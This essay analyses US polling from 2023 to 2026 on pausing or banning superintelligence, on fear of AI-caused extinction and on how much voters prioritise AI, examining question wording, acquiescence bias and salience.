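*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), presents mandatory standards as the public's choice. It says that most voters want measures for the safe use of AI "rather than an outright ban" or no rules at all. AIPI interprets the 63% support for a ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. That interpretation is reasonable, but AIPI also wrote the questions, and they favour standards in two ways.

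First, the description of the standards assumes that they work. Respondents could choose rules under which models have guardrails that prevent AI from escaping human control. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for a much more capable system, and according to the report, researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. Someone who believes the description has little reason to want a ban, since the standards would remove the danger and let progress continue. Support for the ban might have been higher if AIPI had told people that the guardrails might not work.

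The report also says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Some questions elsewhere in the survey do include arguments from both sides, but the three pairings don't mention slower medical research, higher costs or competition from China as drawbacks of either the standards or the ban. The pairings show which option people prefer when no drawbacks are mentioned, and the ban might have done worse, or better, if the questions had included drawbacks for both.

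The choice between standards and a ban is also somewhat artificial. A government could both impose safety standards on existing kinds of AI and prohibit superintelligence until someone shows that it is controllable, which is roughly what many campaigners want. AIPI didn't offer that combination, or a prohibition limited to smarter-than-human AI as an alternative to standards. The 21% therefore measures support for stopping all progress beyond current systems, and support for a narrower prohibition could be a good deal higher.

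The questions also differ in how far they divide the parties. Democrats and Republicans were a point apart on the statement that got 82%, at 84% and 83%. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible and gives the widest gap in the survey as 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines show a 17-point gap on the ban. The parties agree on the principle much more than on the law, which is a good reason not to treat agreement with the principle as support for the law.

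### What happens when pollsters add arguments

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. Days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults what they thought of a six-month pause. The question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It gave no opposing view. Of those asked, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

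Critics complained that the question pushed people towards saying yes, so YouGov tested the wording. Between 7 and 11 April it surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens and randomly assigned each to one of three versions. The first asked only whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The second repeated the original question. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous social and economic benefits.

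Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, ran its own version later that month with 2,444 US adults. It referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, to avoid swaying respondents with the number, and added the opposing view of "other technology leaders". It also included a neutral option.

| Version of the pause question, 2023 | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
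|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll: signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll: no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll: signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll: both sides | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities: both sides, smaller claim about signatories | 51% | 25% | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the first two and excludes everyone who was neutral or unsure. By either measure, results for the three versions in YouGov's experiment were within four points of each other. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the wordings it tested.

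That conclusion is correct but limited, because the experiment was small. With about 333 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 7.5 points between two versions. The signatories' warning raised support by 4 points in this sample, but its true effect could plausibly range from a slight reduction to an 11-point increase. The experiment rules out a very large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

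Everyone in the second poll, including those who saw the version without arguments, had answered questions about whether humanity might die out and whether AI could be the cause before they were asked about the pause. A sentence about profound risks to humanity would therefore not have told them anything new. An experiment that began with the pause question might have found a larger difference between versions.

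Support changed more between YouGov's two polls, falling 8 points, from 69% to 61%, on the same original wording. Chance explains at most about 5 of those points. The first poll took place soon after the letter, when it was in the news, and covered all adults, while the second covered only adult citizens. The questions before the pause question also differed. Any of these differences could have affected support, and together they had at least as much effect as the arguments did.

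The gap of 6 to 10 points between YouGov's results and Rethink Priorities' 51% can't all be put down to more neutral wording, though Rethink Priorities suggests it as a possible explanation. The two organisations also used different panels and different ways of adjusting the results, and such differences can matter a lot. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April and got 70%, which is 15 points higher.

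### Arguments and alternatives

Adding arguments moved support for a pause by about 4 points, while changing the alternative offered moved support for a ban by 42 points. The difference is far too big for the small size of YouGov's experiment to explain.

When YouGov added a critic's view, respondents still had to decide whether to support or oppose a six-month pause, and opposing it didn't mean choosing another policy. A single sentence from unnamed critics gives most people little reason to change their answer, particularly when it comes right after a sentence from the other side. AIPI changed the decision itself when it changed the alternative from no regulation to mandatory standards. A person could give different answers to its two questions without changing their beliefs, as someone at 6 on the strictness scale does.

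This also explains how a ban can have majority support in poll after poll and still lose badly to a milder policy when respondents have to choose between them. Most of the 2025 polls asked about a ban or pause alone, or had respondents rate it separately from other proposals. They show that most people find stopping superintelligence acceptable. But a legislature has to choose between bills, and a question that compares the bills directly is better for predicting which one voters would want it to choose.

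The two surveys are only partly comparable. YouGov asked in 2023 about a six-month pause, and AIPI asked three years later about a ban with no fixed end. YouGov used random groups, whereas AIPI put all its pairings to the same people, some of whom may have tried to be consistent or to vary their answers. A better test would ask random groups about the same ban but give each group different alternatives and arguments. The pattern would probably be the same, but the size of each effect could change.

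### How many people simply agree?

Acquiescence might have inflated the 82%. People may agree automatically because they are being polite, are in a hurry, or don't know the subject and find that agreeing takes less thought. The control of smarter-than-human AI is unfamiliar to most people. Rethink Priorities worries about "pseudo-opinions" on AI, which are answers people make up on the spot because someone has asked.

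Researchers can measure acquiescence by showing a random half of a sample the original statement and the other half its opposite. If everyone had a view and answered sincerely, the shares agreeing with the two versions would add up to 100%. Any excess over 100% comes from people who would have agreed with either version.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a classic version of this test for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one half of a sample of Americans, about 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In the other half, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. These add up to 117%, so about 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both. This was an unusually clear case. The psychologist Jon Krosnick reviewed ten studies of this kind in 1999 and found that, on average, 52% of people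 agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

AIPI used the agree/disagree format for three statements, all of which favour control. Two are described above. The third was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 86% agreed. No respondents saw a reversed statement, such as one saying that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they can control it. The survey therefore can't be used to measure acquiescence, but it is possible to calculate how much would be needed to overturn the result.

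In the worst case, where nobody who agrees automatically wants to hold companies back, an effect of 10 points would reduce the 82% to 72%, and one of 17 points would reduce it to 65%. Support would fall below half only if nearly a third of the sample were agreeing automatically, which is much more than researchers usually find. AIPI also gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks, which should have reduced the influence of some people who were clicking without reading.

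The pairings also offer a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Respondents had to choose between two options, so if acquiescence had hidden a large group who wanted companies left alone, more of them should have shown up here. Only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, the same share that had disagreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI. The check is imperfect because the two questions are about different policies, and opposition reached 17% when the alternative was a ban.

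The survey's other questions suggest that agree/disagree statements produce higher levels of support than more demanding formats. In eight questions, AIPI described a single proposal, gave an argument on each side, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Support ranged from 55% to 71%. Between 82% and 86% agreed with the three agree/disagree statements, which had no opposing arguments. Acquiescence may explain part of the difference, as may the missing arguments and how few people dislike the idea of an off switch, but the survey can't separate these effects.

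Acquiescence might explain some of the 19-point gap between the 82% who agreed with the statement and the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation. But the two questions also differ in what would be prohibited and in whether they mention a law, so acquiescence probably accounts for well under 19 points. It can't explain the further drop from 63% to 21%, because both figures come from forced choices.

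### Definitions, conditions and a slower option

Pollsters also differ in how much they explain. AIPI didn't define "smarter than humans" in its statement, whereas Bryson Gillette gave respondents a long description of superhuman AI.

Two polls from 2023 suggest that a short phrase can change people's answers. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities left out the phrase and found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. It points out that Monmouth's description may have led people to imagine something hostile. But Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, and that alone could have drawn people away from the middle answer, equal amounts of good and harm, which 46% chose in Monmouth's poll.

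The phrase "until proven safe" probably raises support for a ban, because it appeals both to people who want a short delay and to people who expect the proof never to come. It also makes opponents seem to be defending unsafe AI. In the 2025 polls, more people accepted conditional limits than chose "never". But those polls didn't ask random groups about the same ban with and without the condition, so nobody knows how much the phrase raises support.

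Voters preferred mandatory standards to AIPI's ban on all AI progress by 45 points, even though the ban was explicitly temporary and would have ended once research proved more powerful systems safe.

It also matters who decides that the condition has been met. Under the statement that 82% agreed with, companies themselves must demonstrate that it has been met. When AIPI asked who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. At least 44% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the statement and also preferred the government to the companies as judge. The Future of Life Institute similarly found in 2025 that technology companies came only fourth when Americans chose who should determine how advanced AI develops. Replacing "until they can demonstrate" with "until an independent body confirms" would change the policy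 and might change the level of support.

Offering "slow down" beside "stop" has much the same effect as offering standards beside a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Respondents preferred slowing AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. When people can choose slower development, only those who think slowing down isn't enough choose "stop".

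That result is easy to misuse against the campaigners because it concerns AI development in general, including new medical software and tools people already use at work. The 2025 petition would not affect most of that development. Someone who wants AI as a whole to develop more slowly, but wants nobody to build superintelligence, would count as opposing a stop in one poll and supporting a ban in another. To find out how many such people there are, a pollster would need to offer "slow down" and "stop" as alternative answers about superintelligence specifically. ControlAI's British poll asked about both, but its respondents didn't have to choose between them.

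### Would support survive closer questioning?

Polls about slaughterhouses give a reason to doubt even high levels of support for a ban on superintelligence. In 2017 the Sentience Institute found that 47% of US adults agreed with banning slaughterhouses, although nearly all Americans eat meat. Researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the question and got about the same figure. But when Rethink Priorities later questioned people more closely about the policy, support was far lower.

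Many people probably agreed because the word "slaughterhouse" made them think of cruelty to animals, and they didn't consider that a ban would stop them from eating meat. Support for banning superintelligence could be similar if general unease about AI leads people to say yes without thinking about what a government would have to do to enforce a ban.

Unlike closing slaughterhouses, banning superintelligence would take away nothing that people have now, only possible future benefits. Someone who buys meat every week and supports closing slaughterhouses holds two conflicting positions, and a pollster can point this out in a follow-up question. Nobody uses superintelligence, so supporting a ban doesn't conflict with any everyday habit. Experience with existing AI doesn't seem to destroy support for restraint either. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, people who often used AI tools were at least as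 likely as Americans overall to support a pause, whichever version they read. They were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure.

In its third version, YouGov questioned people a little more closely by reminding them of the benefits they might lose, and support stayed at 60%. But the version was only one sentence about a six-month delay. A proper test would describe the monitoring and chip limits in a treaty like MIRI's, and the possibility of another country going ahead anyway.

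The China objection may be the most damaging of these. When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards, it told respondents that opponents feared slowing progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55%, the lowest of the eight proposals that came with arguments on both sides. An international ban goes further than standards, so it would face a stronger form of the same objection, and its support could well fall further.

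What people want instead of a ban also matters. Those who drop a slaughterhouse ban because they want to keep eating meat accept that slaughterhouses will stay open. In AIPI's survey, most people who preferred another option to a ban on more powerful AI chose mandatory safety standards. Given a choice between those standards and no regulation, only 8% chose no regulation.

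## How many people feared that AI could end humanity?

The 2025 figures for Americans range from 16% to 53%, depending on what the pollster asked. In June, 43% told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, including 16% who were "very" concerned. In October, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity at some point, including 20% who thought it "very likely". YouGov did not ask for a numerical probability of extinction in either survey. The Future of Life Institute's pollster did ask for a number, but about "significant harm to humanity", which could be much milder than extinction.

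### Worry and expectation

People often worry about things they don't expect to happen. Most homeowners who buy fire insurance, for example, think their house probably won't burn down. Polls should therefore find more people who are concerned about a danger than people who expect it.

Suppose ten people put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%. If a 5% chance is enough to worry someone, seven of the ten are concerned. Only two think extinction is more likely than not. The average estimate is about 19%, but the median, or middle, estimate is 7.5%. A pollster could truthfully report 70%, 20%, 19% or 7.5% from the same ten answers, depending on the measure used.

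In this example, concern is much more common than expectation. The 2025 polls found the reverse, with 43% concerned in June and 53% calling destruction likely in October. Opinion may have changed in the four months between the surveys. But the October question set no time limit, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in five hundred years could call it likely without being concerned. The question also had no option for people who weren't sure.

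### The poll that found 53%

Yahoo/YouGov interviewed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, starting the day after the Future of Life Institute released its Statement. Respondents judged how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Likely in total | Unlikely in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
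| AI will match people at every kind of mental work | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will be advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

(Some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

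The 53% is only just a majority, given the published margin of error of 3.1 points, and it is the lowest total in the table. The share who thought that AI would escape human control was ten points higher, so at least 10% of the sample expected humans to lose control of AI but didn't expect it to destroy them. Campaigners often treat loss of control as the step that leads to extinction, but a fair number of people seem to think that it could happen without extinction.

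The 53% also includes many people who weren't sure of their answer. In the full sample, 34% chose "somewhat likely" and 20% chose "very likely". Only 14% said the destruction of humanity was "not likely at all", so two-thirds of the sample chose one of the two middle answers.

### Can AI destroy humanity without outsmarting it?

The 53% who expected destruction and the 61% who thought that AI would never surpass human intelligence add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. If the two answers were independent, about 32% would have called both likely.

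The two predictions conflict if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book, AI will kill everyone because it will be far more capable than people. But AI could be deadly without being more intelligent than its makers. Terrorists could use it to design a disease, or a government could let a mediocre system control its missiles. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans in August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% included nuclear war, which an AI could help start without being exceptionally intelligent.

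People who think this way expect the danger to come from AI no smarter than a person, so a ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove it. They might well support the ban anyway, but they would have better reason to support limits on how armies and governments use existing AI.

Respondents may also have taken "destroy humanity" less literally than campaigners do. Yahoo/YouGov asked them as many as 22 other questions about AI before the predictions. These covered fake content, addiction to chatbots, whether chatbots make people dumber, and whether the respondent could ever have a romantic relationship with one. The wording doesn't mention death, so after these questions "AI will destroy humanity" could easily suggest the loss of human company and skills.

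A third possibility is that people use "somewhat likely" loosely. Someone who gives each of two incompatible predictions a 40% chance might call both somewhat likely, particularly if the next answer down is "not very likely". The 20% who thought it "very likely" that AI would destroy humanity and the 22% who thought it "very likely" that AI would never surpass human intelligence could be entirely different people.

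None of this works as well for the prediction about control, which 63% thought likely. It attributes the loss of control to AI becoming "so intellectually advanced", yet at least 24% of respondents must have accepted both that prediction and the one that AI will never surpass human intelligence. The two can be consistent, because people have trouble controlling others who are no cleverer than they are, but it seems doubtful that so many respondents reasoned this way while filling in a long questionnaire.

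The results by party also suggest that people judged each prediction separately. Among Republicans, 29% thought it very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, compared with 19% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to think it very likely that AI would destroy humanity, by 27% to 15%. If people had seen the two predictions as alternatives, the party that was surer of one would tend to be less sure of the other. Party figures can't show how individuals answered, though, so a cross-tabulation of the two questions would be needed to find out how many people held both views.

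Majorities of 53% to 64% agreed with each of the five predictions, both hopeful and alarming, probably in part because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. Most of the 53% who agreed that AI could destroy humanity therefore seem to have found the idea plausible when asked about it. The 20% who chose "very likely" are a better estimate of how many Americans expected this to happen, though even some of them may have been thinking of something other than extinction.

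### A threat to the future of humanity

An academic poll in April had found a similar majority. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. YouGov, which conducted the survey for the university, interviewed 1,081 people between 4 and 9 April and selected 1,000 of them to match the country's adults by sex, age, race and education, according to UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025). The margin of error was 3.7 points.

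The university's press release puts the figure at 55%. Two of the poll's other AI figures also differ by a point between the release and the article, but these differences don't affect any conclusion. The question's wording matters more, and neither account quotes it. Eichen and colleagues write that people "worry" AI will threaten humanity's future but, when giving the results by party, that they "believe" it will. Those could be quite different questions, because people can worry that something will happen without believing that it will.

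In either version, a threat to the future of humanity is much vaguer than extinction. A threat may come to nothing, and humanity's future could get worse in many ways without ending. The poll's other results suggest that respondents took the item as a broad judgement. According to UMass Amherst, only 36% believed that AI would increase inequality, and 39% that it would reduce or eliminate opportunities in their desired field. If respondents had understood the item about humanity as a forecast of extinction, the share expecting extinction would have been about 20 points higher than the share expecting more inequality. Many of them probably meant that AI seemed bad for people in general.

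The word *concerned* can be even vaguer. In June, 50% of adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew uses a probability-based panel, so its sample is better than those of most polls on extinction. But the question doesn't name any particular harm, so it measures general unease. Someone who dislikes automated customer service could give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

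### A number for significant harm

The Future of Life Institute's autumn poll came closest to asking for a probability. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. About half thought it "very likely", which apparently means a rating above 80. By the institute's count, two-thirds gave a rating of 61 or more.

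These numbers are high, but they apply only if safeguards are weak. Someone who trusted the government to insist on safeguards could answer 95 and still feel fairly safe. However, about half of the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Two-thirds had rated the harm at 61 or more, so at least a sixth of the sample must have both expected weak safeguards and thought that harm would probably follow from them.

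"Significant harm" also covers far more than extinction, such as mass unemployment or a wave of fraud. The poll's only item on extinction was in a list of six risks that respondents rated as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. 66% rated "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason, and 23% rated it a bad one.

The 66% could include many people who thought extinction quite improbable, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying may be reason enough to stop. The 23% are harder to understand, since hardly anybody is indifferent to human extinction. Perhaps they thought extinction too far-fetched to count, or were confused by a scale that ran from a "very good reason not to develop" to a very bad one.

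The Future of Life Institute correctly names extinction among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, but all six risks scored between 61% and 66%. Extinction and AI becoming impossible to control each scored 66%, while replacing human decision-making and concentrating power each scored 65%. Differences of a point or so are well within the margin of error, so the poll doesn't show that extinction troubled respondents more than the concentration of power did. They seem to have objected to all six risks about equally.

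### How the question changes the answer

The table arranges the 2025 results by what respondents had to judge. It adds Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which asked about dangerous uses of AI "in the next few years".

| What respondents judged | Survey | Outcome in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov, June | AI causes the end of the human race | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
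| Worry or belief | UMass Amherst, April | AI threatens the future of humanity | 55% or 56% |
| Likelihood, in words | Yahoo/YouGov, October | AI destroys humanity at some point | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat |
| Possibility | Bullfinch Group, September | People could use AI in dangerous ways within a few years | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
| Likelihood, from 0 to 100 | Bryson Gillette, September–October | Significant harm to humanity, without proper safeguards | About half "very likely", two-thirds 61 or more |
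| Strength of a reason | Bryson Gillette, September–October | Potential extinction, as a reason not to build superhuman AI | 66% good, 23% bad |

The time limit in a question can make a very large difference to the answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity in any given year would put the risk at about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and about 63% over two hundred (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). That person could answer "likely" to Yahoo/YouGov's question and "unlikely" to one about the next decade. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction both within 10 years and within 50, which helps show how much the time limit matters. None of the 2025 surveys in the table did this.

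Far more people will agree that AI could do something harmful than that it will end humanity, so even a question with a short time limit can get a high figure. Bullfinch Group got 63% with a limit of a few years, 10 points more than Yahoo/YouGov got with no limit. But Bullfinch asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and its examples ranged from nuclear weapons to blackmailing users, so a respondent who had only blackmail in mind could say yes.

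Pollsters also have to decide where on a scale "likely" begins. In Bryson Gillette's ratings, the share is one half with a cutoff of 81 and two-thirds with a cutoff of 61. On verbal scales, pollsters choose whether to count "somewhat" answers along with "very" answers. Including them raises the figure from 16% to 43% in YouGov's June survey and from 20% to 53% in Yahoo/YouGov's. The two polls differ by 4 points on "very" but by 10 points on the totals, so the "very" figure seems to depend less on the wording.

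Leaving out a "not sure" option probably raised the October figure. Just before the five predictions, Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, with "not sure" as an option. On that question, 47% said mostly negative, 29% equally positive and negative, 10% mostly positive and 13% not sure. So at least 6% of the sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity even though they had not just said its effect would be mostly negative. Among people aged 30 to 44, the share was at least 14%.

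Some of these people may have expected great benefits before humanity was destroyed. Others had probably answered "not sure" to the earlier question and then guessed on this one, which didn't offer that option. If 13% of the sample had also chosen "not sure" about destruction, drawn equally from the "likely" and "unlikely" groups, the share answering "likely" would have fallen from 53% to about 46%. That would still have been more than the roughly 40% answering "unlikely", but it would not have been a majority.

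Undecided people can affect how groups compare. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. Among the public, 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and about 14% took neither side. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Technology workers look slightly more worried than the public when everyone is counted, but slightly less worried when the undecided are excluded, at 46% against 48%. If as many people were undecided in YouGov's June survey on AI, half of those who took a side were concerned about extinction, which is much closer to the October result than the 43% reported in June.

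### Who was more afraid?

Yahoo/YouGov published the most detailed breakdown. These are the shares of each group who thought AI likely to destroy humanity:

| Group | Very likely | Likely in total |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 48% |
| Women | 21% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 17% | 45% |
| Aged 30–44 | 23% | 58% |
| Aged 45–64 | 23% | 59% |
| Aged 65 and over | 13% | 47% |
| Democrats | 15% | 48% |
| Independents | 16% | 56% |
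| Republicans | 27% | 57% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 22% | 56% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 19% | 57% |
| Over $100,000 | 15% | 46% |

Chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between men and women, 8 between Democrats and Republicans, and 9 between two of the age or income groups, after a rough allowance for weighting. The larger gaps in the table all exceed these figures, though the gap between the parties does so only slightly. Black respondents (46%) were less likely than white (55%) or Hispanic (58%) respondents to expect destruction, but the sample included too few Black respondents for a firm conclusion.

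Middle-aged people were more afraid than the young or the old. But in the Future of Life Institute's poll, the people who wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it is safe, tended to be older than the country as a whole. Many people over 65 must therefore want to stop superintelligence for some reason other than expecting AI to destroy humanity. Women were more afraid than men and also more likely to want a halt.

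Republicans were nearly twice as likely as Democrats to think AI very likely to destroy humanity, but also slightly more likely to rule it out, with 16% choosing "not likely at all" against 12% of Democrats. The gap was smaller between people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 55% of whom expected AI to destroy humanity, and Kamala Harris's voters, 50% of whom did. Chance could easily account for that difference.

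Democrats were more fearful in other polls. In the Massachusetts poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saw a threat to humanity's future, according to Eichen and colleagues. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the end of the human race. Perhaps Democrats are more willing to say they are concerned about a technology, while Republicans are more willing to predict disaster. But the three questions differed and the gaps were only 7 to 9 points, so the safer conclusion is that neither party is consistently more afraid of AI.

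Answers differed much more by knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette found that 79% of people who scored high on its test of what AI can do considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 65% of those who scored in the middle and 48% of those who scored low. On the question about significant harm, 67%, 52% and 30% of these groups answered "very likely".

The test favours people who are already worried about AI. Low scorers might also have been less engaged with the survey and less willing to call anything a good reason. Respondents rated benefits as well as risks, which provides a check on this. High scorers were on average only 8 points more likely than low scorers to call a benefit of superhuman AI a good reason to build it, but 25 points more likely to call a risk a good reason not to. Lack of engagement therefore explains only a small part of the 31-point gap on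 extinction, and the bias in the test could explain considerably more.

People who merely say they know a lot about AI also seem to be more afraid. MarketingProfs reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, though, people who claimed advanced knowledge were unusually willing to let companies build superhuman AI. Both findings could be right, because some enthusiasts take the danger seriously and want to go ahead anyway, as several heads of AI companies have said they do.

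## How much did the issue matter to people beside other concerns?

The issue mattered very little to people compared with other concerns, by every measure pollsters used. Americans who wanted superintelligence stopped, or who thought AI might end humanity, hardly ever named AI when asked what mattered most to them.

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. A majority that cares little about an issue can lose to a smaller group that cares more. Suppose 640 of every 1,000 voters want superintelligence stopped and 160 want development to continue, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's poll found. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs a ban gains about six votes and loses eight, while a candidate who never mentions it loses almost none.

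### What people name when nobody prompts them

Each month Gallup telephones a random sample of about 1,000 adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup offers no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem. Rethink Priorities points out, about a similar question on extinction, that an open question is more likely to reveal what is already "top of mind".

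Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which under 0.5% of people named in March 2025, according to Gallup (2025). Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) and *Consumption Habits* (2026) cover October 2025 to July 2026. The category reached 1% in December and April and stayed below 0.5% in the other eight months. In July, fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed named it, while 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Forecasters had also expected a low figure, estimating 1.15% for the end of 2025 on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*.

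Some answers about AI, such as "AI taking our jobs", may have been counted under unemployment or another category. But only 1% to 3% of people named unemployment or jobs in any of those months, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total for AI would be about 4%.

Gallup collected all these figures before September 2026, when the possibility of extinction became mainstream news, so they can't show whether the coverage made AI matter more to people. That month, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

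Slightly more people name AI as a top issue when a poll lists it as an option. In June 2026 the pollster Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest and second biggest issues from a list of 16 that included AI. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a total of 4%, compared with 46% for the cost of living (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). A few days later, a survey of 2,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026) let people answer in their own words. The economy came first with 34%, and AI didn't get a category, although climate did with 1%.

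There are two reasons not to write the issue off. In Echelon Insights' survey, abortion and gun rights each totalled 2%, half as much as AI, and nobody would call either of them unimportant in American elections. Each has a committed minority who vote on it, which an average across all voters hides. AI has also been gaining ground. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues but says that it had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. (An issue near the bottom does have the most room to rise.)

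### AI among the ways humanity might end

Low salience could simply mean that people don't rank extinction, from any cause, among the country's problems. YouGov's survey of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025 avoids that difficulty, because it compared AI only with other possible ends of the human race. Respondents could choose up to three causes as the most likely. These are YouGov's results, with the splits by party and for the youngest and oldest respondents:

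| Cause | All | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% | 49% | 26% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% | 21% | 11% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 14% | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 19% | 9% | 9% |
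| The bees dying out | 11% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% | 3% | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

AI ranked fifth among the causes people chose, behind asteroids and level with volcanoes. The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain its rank. People who gave an answer named about 2.3 causes on average, so at least three in ten could have named another. The difference between the parties on AI could be due to chance, but the youngest and oldest respondents differed by more than chance would explain.

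AI had been no higher in 2023, when about 17% chose it on YouGov's question and 55% chose nuclear war, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). In its own poll of April 2023, Rethink Priorities allowed people only one choice, and AI came last of the five named threats. An estimated 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic.

A ranking like this measures how likely people think AI is to cause a disaster compared with other dangers, not how likely they think it is in absolute terms or how much they care. Someone who puts nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic first may still think AI is quite dangerous.

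### Expecting extinction, voting on something else

*The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

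Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and put AI in their top two issues, which is around 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be nil or several points, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. Most of the voters who did prioritize AI were probably worried about something else, such as their jobs.

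It is too strong to say that people don't care, since the poll allowed only two priorities and a person can care a good deal about a third or fourth. Still, one would expect someone who sincerely believed that a technology would probably kill their children to rank it above the price of petrol.

### Do people mean it?

People readily tell pollsters that they are concerned about a danger, but they may not seriously believe in it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion could end the human race, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine of the causes it listed. When people had to choose three causes in 2025, only 2% chose aliens.

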